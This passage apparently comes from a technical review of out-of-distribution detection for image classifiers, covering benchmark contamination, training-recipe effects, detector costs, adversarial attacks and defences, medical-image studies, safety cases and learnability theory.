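Balachandran found a different kind of contamination in July 2026. A detector that measures how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off had an AUROC of 32.6% on a collection of scanned documents. The class treated as OOD was "Memo", but the training data for both the network and the detector included memos as ID examples. The detector therefore ranked memos as more familiar than the ID test documents, which it had not seen.

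Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detector, and its AUROC rose to 91.1%. AUROC also rose from 55.5% to 93.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 63.4% to 92.4% for nearest neighbours, so the error had affected those detectors too.

This mistake is easy to make when the class used for a near-OOD test is taken from the training set. Balachandran proposed a check that doesn't require retraining the network. If a simple classifier with access to the labels separates the "OOD" class almost perfectly, but every detector fitted only to ID data scores below 65%, that class may have been in the training data. In controlled tests, the check found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

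Balachandran then applied it to 24 standard ID/OOD dataset pairs. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a clean but very hard pair. The usual practice of taking OOD images from another dataset does not seem to cause this error, so the finding gives no general reason to doubt the OpenOOD results.

### The same detector on differently trained networks

Most comparisons on ImageNet use one standard ResNet-50. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture and training images fixed but varied the training recipe. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, using eight OOD datasets that ranged from near-OOD photographs to digits and synthetic images.

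In this study, the average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then declined slightly, whereas many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier is also better at detection. The rise came mainly from networks with adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. The decline was very weak overall (a rank correlation of −0.08) but pronounced for ReAct and SCALE. Recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more.

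Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%. The particular pairing of detector and training recipe accounted for 21%, far more than either the detector or the recipe alone. Without the near-OOD sets, on which nearly everything did poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

SCALE had the best average rank, about 5 out of 21, but like ASH and ReAct it did best or nearly best on the standard network, the kind it was probably developed on. GRAM ranked second. This 2020 method compares correlations between features at several layers with those of the training images, and its AUROC was on average less than two points lower on the other networks than on the standard one.

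GRAM had ranked near the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results, with 62% on near-OOD and 80% on far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation closer to the original and added OOD images that are very unlike photographs. A low benchmark rank can therefore reflect the code or the choice of test images as well as the method.

They also measured how well each method separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images and, separately, from misclassified ones. For MSP, the AUROC was 91% against the correctly classified images but 68% against the misclassified ones. Nearest neighbours scored 89% and 84%, and GRAM scored 90% against both groups. Like ODIN, MSP therefore tends to reject difficult ID images along with the OOD ones.

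A November 2025 study by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the architecture and training method and used smaller datasets, from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes performed best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. The OpenOOD results on ImageNet show a similar pattern, with nearest neighbours scoring five points below MSP on near-OOD images and five points above it on far-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10, however, nearest neighbours led on both.

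Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ranking of detectors depends on how tightly the training features of each class cluster around their mean, and on how well those means line up with the weights of the last layer. They used eight such measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors for a new network, without any OOD images. The method learned from one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and chose detectors for another, ResNet-18. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best available one than any single fixed choice did, closing 55% to 80% of the gap. This somewhat overstates the method's practical benefit, because an engineer would still have to pick one detector from the shortlist.

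### What each detector costs

The families differ at least as much in the resources they need as in accuracy. The table starts from an existing classifier and leaves out the choice of threshold, which requires only in-distribution (ID) images.

| Detector | Work for each input | Extra training | Extra storage | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | One forward pass | None | None | None |
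| ODIN | Two forward passes, one backward pass | None | None | For tuning, in the original version |
| MC dropout | Several forward passes | None, if the network has dropout | None | None |
| Deep ensemble | One pass through each network | Usually four more networks | Usually four more networks | None |
| Density model of pixels | One pass each through the classifier and the density model | A separate model | A separate model | None |
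| Mahalanobis distance | One forward pass, then distances to the classes | None | Class means and a covariance matrix | None, if it uses one layer |
| Nearest neighbours | One forward pass, then a search | None | Training features | None, or a few for tuning |
| CSI | Many passes, over rotations and crops | A new network | Training features | None |
| Outlier exposure | One forward pass | Retraining or fine-tuning | None | A large collection for training |

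ODIN needs a backward pass to compute its gradient, which takes more computation than a forward pass. In their test, Shafaei and colleagues used seven passes for MC dropout and five networks for the ensemble, so both required more computation than ODIN. Both were also worse at detection.

Pasarkar and Dieng timed several detectors on ImageNet, including the network's running time. On a ResNet-50, a score from the logits took 0.6 milliseconds per image, VNS took 0.8, and AdaSCALE, which uses gradients, took 2.5. The relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features took 65 milliseconds, although it needs only one forward pass.

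Much of that time is probably avoidable. Multiplying by a covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes about 4 million multiplications, and repeating this for each of 1,000 classes takes about 4 billion. But the classes share one covariance matrix Σ, so one can choose a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and write each squared distance as

‖Wf(x) − Wμ_c‖²

A program can compute Wf(x) once per image and store every Wμ_c in advance. All 1,000 distances then take about 6 million multiplications.

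The nearest-neighbour detector requires more memory. A ResNet-50 produces about 2.5 billion feature values for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sun and colleagues kept only 1% of the images with little loss of performance, which reduces this to 100 megabytes. VNS also worked about as well when Pasarkar and Dieng fitted it to 1% of the training images. Both detectors still require some training data, which the publisher of a pretrained network may not provide.

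Retraining can take far more computation than any of this. Zhang and colleagues found CSI too computationally demanding to run on ImageNet. They also left outlier exposure out of their full ImageNet test because the training set already covered 1,000 varied classes, which made it hard to find training outliers that did not overlap with the OOD test images.

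## Tests with adversarial inputs and medical images, 2022 to 2026

The shared benchmarks don't include attempts to deceive the detector, and nearly all their images show everyday objects and scenes. Both gaps matter in practice, and other researchers have tested detectors on deliberately altered images and on X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides.

### How an attack works

An attacker who knows the network can alter an image much as ODIN does, by moving every pixel value a small amount ε in the direction that raises the detection score. These changes add up because an image has so many values. A common limit is ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels, which does not alter what the picture shows. If pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1 and the score's derivatives average 0.05 in size over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the change raises the score by about 4.8. In Liu and colleagues'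 example, the energy scores of a CIFAR-10 image and a house number differed by only 4.1.

The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel value within ε of the original.

An attacker can make the detector accept an OOD image by raising its score, or cause a false alarm by lowering the score of an ID image. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when fog covers the road. An attacker with access to the camera feed could make the fog look familiar to the detector, so the car would not slow down.

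### Detectors before and after an attack

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked ordinary detectors and several that their inventors had designed to resist attacks. Most of the latter use adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Applied to ID images alone, this teaches a classifier nothing about attacked OOD images. ATOM therefore trains on attacked outliers, and ALOE attacks both kinds of image:

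L = E_ID[max_δ CE(f(x + δ), y)] + λ E_outliers[max_δ CE(f(x + δ), uniform)]

Here CE is the usual classification loss, f(x) is the classifier's output, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the image, to maximize the loss, and training adjusts the network to minimize it. The second term is outlier exposure using outliers that the attacker has altered, much like Hein and colleagues' earlier training on altered noise images.

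Azizmalayeri and colleagues also proposed a defence, ATD, which trains a second network on features from an adversarially trained classifier. This network learns to separate ID features from the features of real outliers and from artificial features. The table gives AUROC at ε = 8/255, averaged over eight OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Detector | No attack | ID images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
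|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, MSP | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, MSP | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The transformer with the Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on unaltered images, but when the attacker could change both ID and OOD images, practically every OOD image scored above every ID image. This is the hardest test because the two changes push the scores towards each other, which effectively doubles the attacker's budget.

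Some older defences had looked better because their developers tested them with weaker attacks. ALOE's developers used ε = 1/255, and OSAD's developers attacked the classifier instead of the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered ID images to attack the classifier, OSAD's AUROC was 81%, but it fell to 54% when they attacked the detection score.

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the network. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested ATD against input changes computed on other networks, and its AUROC stayed at 86% or higher. An attacker who doesn't know the network is evidently much less dangerous, at least to ATD.

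### Stronger training, and its cost

ATD's average includes easy datasets such as MNIST, and later tests on CIFAR-100 alone were less favourable. HALO, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, trains the classifier to give nearly the same output before and after an attack, for both in-distribution images and outliers. In a two-dimensional example, they showed that training against one direction of attack did not protect against the other.

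*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) proposed AROS, which needs no outlier images. AROS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws artificial OOD features from the regions of low density. A differential equation then moves each feature vector towards a stable point, with separate points for ID and OOD inputs. For example, the one-dimensional equation dz/dt = −z shrinks a disturbance of 0.1 to less than 0.001 by t = 5. AROS learns a more complicated equation, which training encourages to be stable in the same way.

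The two papers share a test, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and both attacked at ε = 8/255.

| Detector | Tested by | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| ATD | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 80.1% | 35.0% |
| HALO | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 83.4% | 48.9% |
| CSI | Mirzaei and Mathis | 92.2% | 3.6% |
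| ATD | Mirzaei and Mathis | 82.0% | 37.1% |
| AROS | Mirzaei and Mathis | 88.2% | 80.1% |

The papers report similar results for ATD, which suggests that their attacks were of similar strength. AROS scores far higher than the other methods on these figures, and its AUROC was still 76% under the strongest attack Mirzaei and Mathis tried. Without the stability terms in its training, its AUROC fell to 18% under PGD. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not include AROS in their comparison, and a lead this large needs independent testing.

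Robust detectors perform somewhat worse on unaltered images, where HALO scores seven points below outlier exposure and AROS scores four points below CSI. Adversarial training also takes much more computation. HALO, for example, runs a ten-step attack on every training batch. Adversarial training usually lowers the classifier's accuracy too, and lower accuracy was associated with worse detection in tests by Krumpl and colleagues.

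### Protecting a finished network

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid retraining. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the input, computes an existing score for each, and takes the median m. It also measures how much the scores vary, using their median distance d from m. If τ is the threshold that 95% of held-out ID images exceed, the new score is

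s(x) = min(τ, m) + max(0, m − τ) × (1 + λ/d)

Only images above the threshold get a bonus, which is larger when their scores vary less. With τ = 10 and λ = 0.05, an image with a median of 12 scores 12.2 if its variation is 0.5 and 13 if its variation is 0.1.

More noise gives more protection but obscures more of the image. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The base score is GEN, which is entropy-based. Only the OOD images were attacked.

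| Noise level | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose a level of 0.1. The 54% is a large improvement on the 3.5% that GEN alone scored at ε = 8/255, but it is barely better than guessing. ROSS is more useful against weaker attacks. It raised the running time only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, because the graphics processor handles the copies together. ODIN's own alteration of the input gave almost no protection. Under the stronger attack, ODIN's AUROC was 5.6%, compared with 3.8% for MSP.

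### Certificates

A defence that survives every known attack may fail against a new one. Certified detection replaces the test with a proof that no change within the limit can raise the confidence on a given image above a stated value. In the earlier two-class example, Hein and colleagues' guarantee for RBF networks means that no input more than 2.2 units from every training example gets more than 55% confidence. An attack that changes each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255 moves the image by at most √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.7 units. It therefore cannot raise the confidence above 55% on an image that starts at least 3.9 units from every training example. The proof covers only confidence on distant images and does not prevent false alarms on ID ones. It also depends on pixel distance, which separates many real OOD images from ID ones poorly.

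A detector can also stay within a certified limit on false alarms while missing most outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests WARDEN, a detector that has such a limit and learns from suspected outliers during use. The simulated attacker moved the features of each outlier towards those of the nearest ID example. The average false-alarm rate stayed within the limit, falling from 5.8% to 4.5%. But the share of outliers caught fell from 61.5% to 4.1% when the attacker moved the features halfway, and to 0.4% at three quarters of the way. The attacker changed features directly and by large amounts, so the results do not show what a small change to an image could do.

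Random noise can make detectors fail even without an attacker. When Mirzaei and Mathis added it to both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, CSI's AUROC fell from 92% to 55%, while AROS's fell only from 88% to 84%.

### Ink and colour charts in skin photographs

Medical images also contain unplanned changes, such as ink a doctor drew around a mole. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that the colour of the ink affects whether a detector flags it. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

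Anthony and colleagues labelled 11,355 images from three public datasets by the colour of the artefact (foreign object) in each. Nearly all were skin photographs with ink or colour charts. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions on photographs without artefacts, then treated photographs with artefacts as OOD. Adding ink is a covariate shift because it doesn't change the diagnosis, but it can still mislead the classifier. Accuracy was 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink and nine points lower on those with black ink.

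Detectors were better at detecting red ink, which resembles the lesions, than green, purple or black ink. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. This contradicts the usual expectation that OOD inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data.

The photographs with red artefacts might have differed in ways other than colour, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did worse on charts whose colour was unlike a lesion's.

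An experiment with chest X-rays supports the link between detection performance and what the classifier was trained to examine. The classifier was trained to identify enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the artefacts were small squares added to the images. Detection by Mahalanobis distance was on average 6.3% worse for dark squares than for bright ones. After Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, detection was 4.3% worse for bright squares than for dark ones.

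The study covered 40 detectors, grouped by how they work. The table gives the average fall in AUROC from similar to dissimilar colours on the real skin photographs, with its standard deviation.

| Group | Examples | Fall in AUROC, points |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based | MSP, ODIN, ReAct, MC dropout, deep ensembles | 1.5 ± 1.1 |
| Feature-based | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, GRAM | 7.1 ± 1.8 |
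| Changes to training | CIDER, outlier exposure, a Bayesian network | 6.5 ± 6.2 |
| Separate models | A normalizing flow, two diffusion detectors | 6.8 ± 7.7 |

A detector can show only a small fall and still perform poorly. On colour charts of dissimilar colours, the best feature-based detector reached an AUROC of 96%, while no confidence-based one exceeded 77%. On ink of dissimilar colours, the best detector in each group scored about 75%. Only one method, a diffusion detector that measures reconstruction error pixel by pixel, had no fall on any of the three skin tests (ink, real charts and recoloured charts). Anthony and colleagues left out CLIP and similar models because their pretraining probably included these public images.

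Feature-based detectors suffer more, probably because many of them, like the Mahalanobis distance, give little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. In the skin classifiers, directions sensitive to the artefact's colour tended to have high variance (rank correlation 0.47).

Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several detectors. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using the colour charts and tested the change on ink, so the method requires some example artefacts, but not of the kind being tested. Randomly changing colours during training was less reliable. A mild version raised the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 86% to 90% for similar ink and from 70% to 77% for dissimilar ink, but made some other detectors worse. A strong version also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

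### Unfamiliar cancers on tissue slides

In pathology, the OOD input may be a disease that the classifier was never meant to diagnose. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested detectors on more than 14,700 slides from five medical consortia. In most tests, the ID classes were the two most common subtypes of lung cancer. The near-OOD slides showed cancers of the breast, colon and pancreas, whose tissue can look almost identical to one of the lung subtypes.

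Their method, ZIO, uses an encoder trained on pathology images and text. For each ID class, it averages two normalised vectors, one from the written names of the disease and one from a single example slide, and normalises the result to get w_c. If z is the normalised vector of a new slide, the score is

s(x) = max over c of z·w_c

Kahya and colleagues compared ZIO with 40 other detectors, all using the same encoder. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

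| Detector | Pancreas | Colon | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.9% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| ODIN | 78.1% | 71.1% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.9% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| CIDER | 79.3% | 81.4% | 83.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 83.6% | 79.2% | 85.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.1% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| ZIO | 96.6% | 98.8% | 95.5% |

Part of ZIO's lead may come from the way Kahya and colleagues ran the other methods. They trained a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, on the encoder's vectors and applied the detectors to that network, whereas ZIO uses the vectors directly. On the pancreatic slides, using the example slides alone, without text, already gave 94.0%. The encoder may also have learned about the OOD cancers during pretraining, as CLIP may have with everyday objects.

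In the lung, ZIO detected non-cancerous conditions with an AUROC of 97% to 98% and rare cancers with an AUROC of 87%. It outperformed the best of the five strongest competing methods by 7 to 22 points. Rare brain cancers were harder to detect. With seven types as the ID classes and 118 others as OOD, ZIO wrongly accepted 28% of the OOD slides at the usual threshold. It accepted 71% when it used a different encoder that processes small patches of a slide separately.

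### What a safety case requires

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews detection from the standpoint of engineers who must show that a system is safe. They first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a car built for Europe, this domain excludes Chinese traffic signs but includes rare European ones, even if the training data contain too few examples for the car to recognise them. A detector should flag both kinds of sign, but a rare European sign also means the engineers need more data.

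Hodge and colleagues want a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of a request for "a robust OOD detector". Anthony and colleagues' results suggest that the requirement must also specify the OOD inputs, since a detector could pass with red ink and fail with black. It should also account for how rare OOD inputs are, because that determines how many alarms will be false.

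The system must also be able to act on an alarm in time, for example by calling a human operator or switching to a safe fallback, so engineers have to plan for the detector when they design the system. Hodge and colleagues recommend that the detector output a measure of uncertainty as well as a yes-or-no answer, and that monitoring continue throughout the system's life, because cameras degrade and surroundings change.

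The experiments on attacks and medical images all used stored data. Kahya and colleagues' slides came from real patients at many institutions, but the researchers chose which diseases to count as OOD and how many slides of each to include. Their results do not show how many alarms a pathologist would receive in a week, or how many would be worth investigating.

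## What in-distribution data alone can teach a detector, from 2022

Most detectors learn from ID data alone, because nobody can collect future unfamiliar inputs in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm can learn detection this way with the kind of guarantee that learning theory gives for ordinary classification. They proved it impossible under several broad sets of conditions, but found narrower conditions under which it is possible. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results from error rates to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

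### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues consider a collection of possible pairs of distributions, one ID and one OOD. The algorithm trains only on examples from the ID distribution, and its detector is then tested on a mixture of the two. Detection is learnable for the collection if, as the training set grows, the expected error approaches the lowest error that the available decision rules allow. The same rate must hold for every pair and any share of OOD inputs.

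When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, an algorithm cannot learn the best rule from ID data alone, because the best rule depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose ID inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3. If OOD inputs are rare, the best rule accepts numbers between 1 and 2, and if they are common, it rejects them. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that learning is possible only if a single rule is nearly the best possible both for ID inputs alone and for OOD inputs alone.

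Using AUROC does not remove the difficulty, even though AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Wang and Xiao (2026) prove a related limit in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Suppose an old score ranks input x above input y, and a new score reverses them. If every ID input is x and every OOD input is y, the old score has an AUROC of 100% and the new one 0%. Any new score that reverses even one pair must therefore do worse for some choice of distributions. These distributions are artificial, but the result rules out a score that improves on MSP for every choice of distributions.

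Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, decision rules with a finite VC dimension are not guaranteed to be able to learn detection, although they can learn classification. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. The paper also shows that some simple ReLU network with MSP, a temperature-scaled softmax or the energy score can learn detection for all non-overlapping pairs if, and only if, the number of possible inputs is finite.

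Digital images meet that condition, but this offers little practical help. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. An algorithm could accept the images in its training set and reject all others. It would never accept an OOD image, and it would reject fewer ID images as the set grew. In the worst case, however, it would need about as many training images as there are possible images.

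Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability so that the algorithm can keep drawing ID examples until it has enough, and the number may depend on the ID distribution. The table compares this with the stricter definition, which requires the number to be fixed in advance.

| Assumption about the ID and OOD distributions | Number of examples may vary | Number fixed in advance |
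|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and one has a density with a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the ID region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
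| As above, and the ID distribution has a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

In the first case, all OOD inputs might be copies of a single input that is absent from the training data. A detector that guards against this has to reject everything it has not seen, including most new ID inputs. If half of all inputs are OOD, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% for some pair of distributions, while guessing gives 50%.

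A known gap of τ between in-distribution and OOD inputs solves the problem, because an input within τ of a training example cannot be OOD. The detector can accept all such inputs and reject the rest, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. Fang and colleagues note that in this case the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible error if the inputs occupy a bounded region.

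The number of examples can still be enormous. If the ID data fill a ball of diameter 10τ, covering it takes at least 25 balls of radius τ in two dimensions, and at least 10²¹⁴⁷ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Real images vary along far fewer dimensions, which is one reason distances between features work better than distances between pixels.

The smoothness condition also covers some near-OOD inputs, whose learnability Fang and colleagues had left open. Suppose the ID density can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The density is zero at every OOD input, so a point where it equals 0.3 is at least 0.3 units from all of them. A detector can estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough. But an engineer must know in advance either the limit on how fast the density changes or the gap τ, and can't learn from ID data how close future OOD inputs will come.

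### Atypical features and uncertain labels

The detector in these theorems can use everything in the input, whereas most practical detectors use only what a trained classifier computes from it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that this makes practical detectors unsuitable for the task. Distance-based scores measure whether an input's features are atypical, and scores such as MSP measure whether its label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

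An OOD input can have features typical of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart.

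To see whether networks trained on more classes avoid this, Li and colleagues took two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on their features to tell ID images from OOD ones. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from labelled OOD images, which a real detector does not have. On difficult test sets such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two kinds of image. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. But a detector without any OOD examples is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

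Label uncertainty can be low for OOD images and high for ID images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it, so a good classifier should have high label uncertainty on them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data, scores based on the logits had AUROCs of about 60%. Earlier researchers studying reject rules had warned about this confusion of ambiguity with novelty.

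However, the same kinds of score did about as well as guessing on striped textures, which the networks labelled as confidently as they labelled ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues found that MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, had shown the same problem in a case simple enough to calculate. Two equally common classes follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means of −2 and 2. A perfect classifier gives the second class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)). Its MSP is 50% at x = 0 and almost exactly 100% at x = 6, even though the data are about 800 times as dense at 0.

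One of Li and colleagues' tests is less convincing. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. All the logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of the pairs as in-distribution, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and an engineer may well want the model to classify these pairs rather than reject them.

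Bayesian averaging does not supply what is missing, because its uncertainty is also about labels. Li and colleagues showed this using the last-layer Laplace approximation of Kristiadi and colleagues. They took fixed features from an ImageNet network and trained the last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added ID data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection fell towards the level of a single network. D'Angelo and Henning had reached the same conclusion through a thought experiment. Li and colleagues' experiment shows only that averaging loses its advantage with enough data, not that it is harmful. This is consistent with Raina and Schmah's good results on small training sets.

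### What the ID density leaves out

A density model does describe where the ID data lie. Morteza and Li define the ideal detector as a threshold on the ID density p(x). Li and colleagues reject this view, because the probability that an input is OOD also depends on the OOD density q(x). By Bayes' rule, if a share π of inputs is OOD,

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = (π / (1 − π)) × q(x) / p(x)

The paper's example is one-dimensional. ID inputs follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). Suppose both are equally common. An input at −3 has a low ID density of 0.004, but the odds are almost 3,000 to 1 that it is ID, because the OOD density there is even lower. An input at 2 has a higher ID density of 0.054, but the odds are about 7 to 1 that it is OOD. A threshold on p(x) would flag the input at −3 first.

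The cost in AUROC is easy to calculate. Let x be a random ID input and y a random OOD input. The density score ranks x higher when |x| < |y|, which happens when y − x and y + x have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each has mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 92.1%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). The AUROC is therefore

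0.921² + 0.079² = 85.5%

The ratio p(x) / q(x) equals exp(2 − 2x), which falls as x increases. It ranks x above y whenever x < y, so its AUROC is 92.1%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other score has a higher AUROC.

Li and colleagues then consider a density model N(μ, 1) with an adjustable mean μ. It fits the ID data best at μ = 0, but detects OOD inputs increasingly well as μ moves towards minus infinity. A worse density model can therefore be a better detector, though this depends on the OOD inputs being on the right. The table adds two other cases.

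| Score | OOD inputs around 2 | OOD inputs around −2 | Half around each |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ID density, μ = 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Misfitted density, μ = −1 | 91.9% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| Density ratio for OOD inputs around 2 | 92.1% | 7.9% | 50.0% |

If OOD inputs are equally common on both sides, the true ID density ranks inputs in the same order as the correct density ratio, so it is the best possible score. The example shows how much knowledge about the OOD inputs can help a detector, and how badly the detector can fail if that knowledge is wrong. It does not show that ID density is a bad choice without that knowledge.

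The disadvantage of having only ID data grows with the number of features. Suppose many independent features all follow N(0, 1) on ID inputs, and OOD inputs differ only in the first, whose mean is 2. A detector that uses this feature alone has an AUROC of 92%. Without OOD examples, there is no reason to prefer one feature to another, so a detector might measure the distance from the ID mean over all of them. Its AUROC is then about 70% with ten features and 58% with 100. For Gaussian features, Balachandran proves that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on how far the OOD mean lies from the ID mean, scaled by the spread of the data, but not on the direction of the shift.

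Li and colleagues measured this loss in their four ImageNet networks. They found the main directions of variation in the features of both ID and OOD images, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But for one of the transformers, the directions that suited ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. Features chosen using one kind of OOD image may therefore not work for another.

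They also deliberately worsened the density model by gradually replacing the covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with that of a round cluster. With each step, the model fitted the ID features less well, yet its AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose. Balachandran suggests an explanation based on other networks, where 86% to 94% of the difference between ID and OOD inputs lay in the 10% of directions with the highest variance. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions the least weight.

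Morteza and Li had tried the opposite approach. Their score, GEM, equals the logarithm of the ID density, apart from a constant, if the features follow Gaussian clusters of equal size and shape. GEM was closer to the ideal density than the Mahalanobis distance, but it did not improve detection. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 37.2%, compared with 37.0% for the Mahalanobis distance, and both scored 57.0% on CIFAR-100.

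The density a model assigns also depends on the level of detail at which it describes the data. Li and colleagues imagine ID data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, an average dog breed is 100 times rarer than an average cat breed. A model that describes the data breed by breed gives dogs a much lower density, while a model that only distinguishes dogs from cats treats the two alike. The second model is better for detecting other animals, but nothing in the ID data determines which level of detail to use.

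### Outlier exposure

The most direct way to supply the missing information is to train on examples of OOD inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed this in 2018 under the name outlier exposure. The classifier learns from ID images with their labels, and from a large set of other images, called outliers, for which the target is equal probability for every class. As Li and colleagues write it, with λ for the weight of the outliers, the loss is

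L = E_ID[CE(f(x), y)] + λ E_outliers[CE(f(x′), uniform)]

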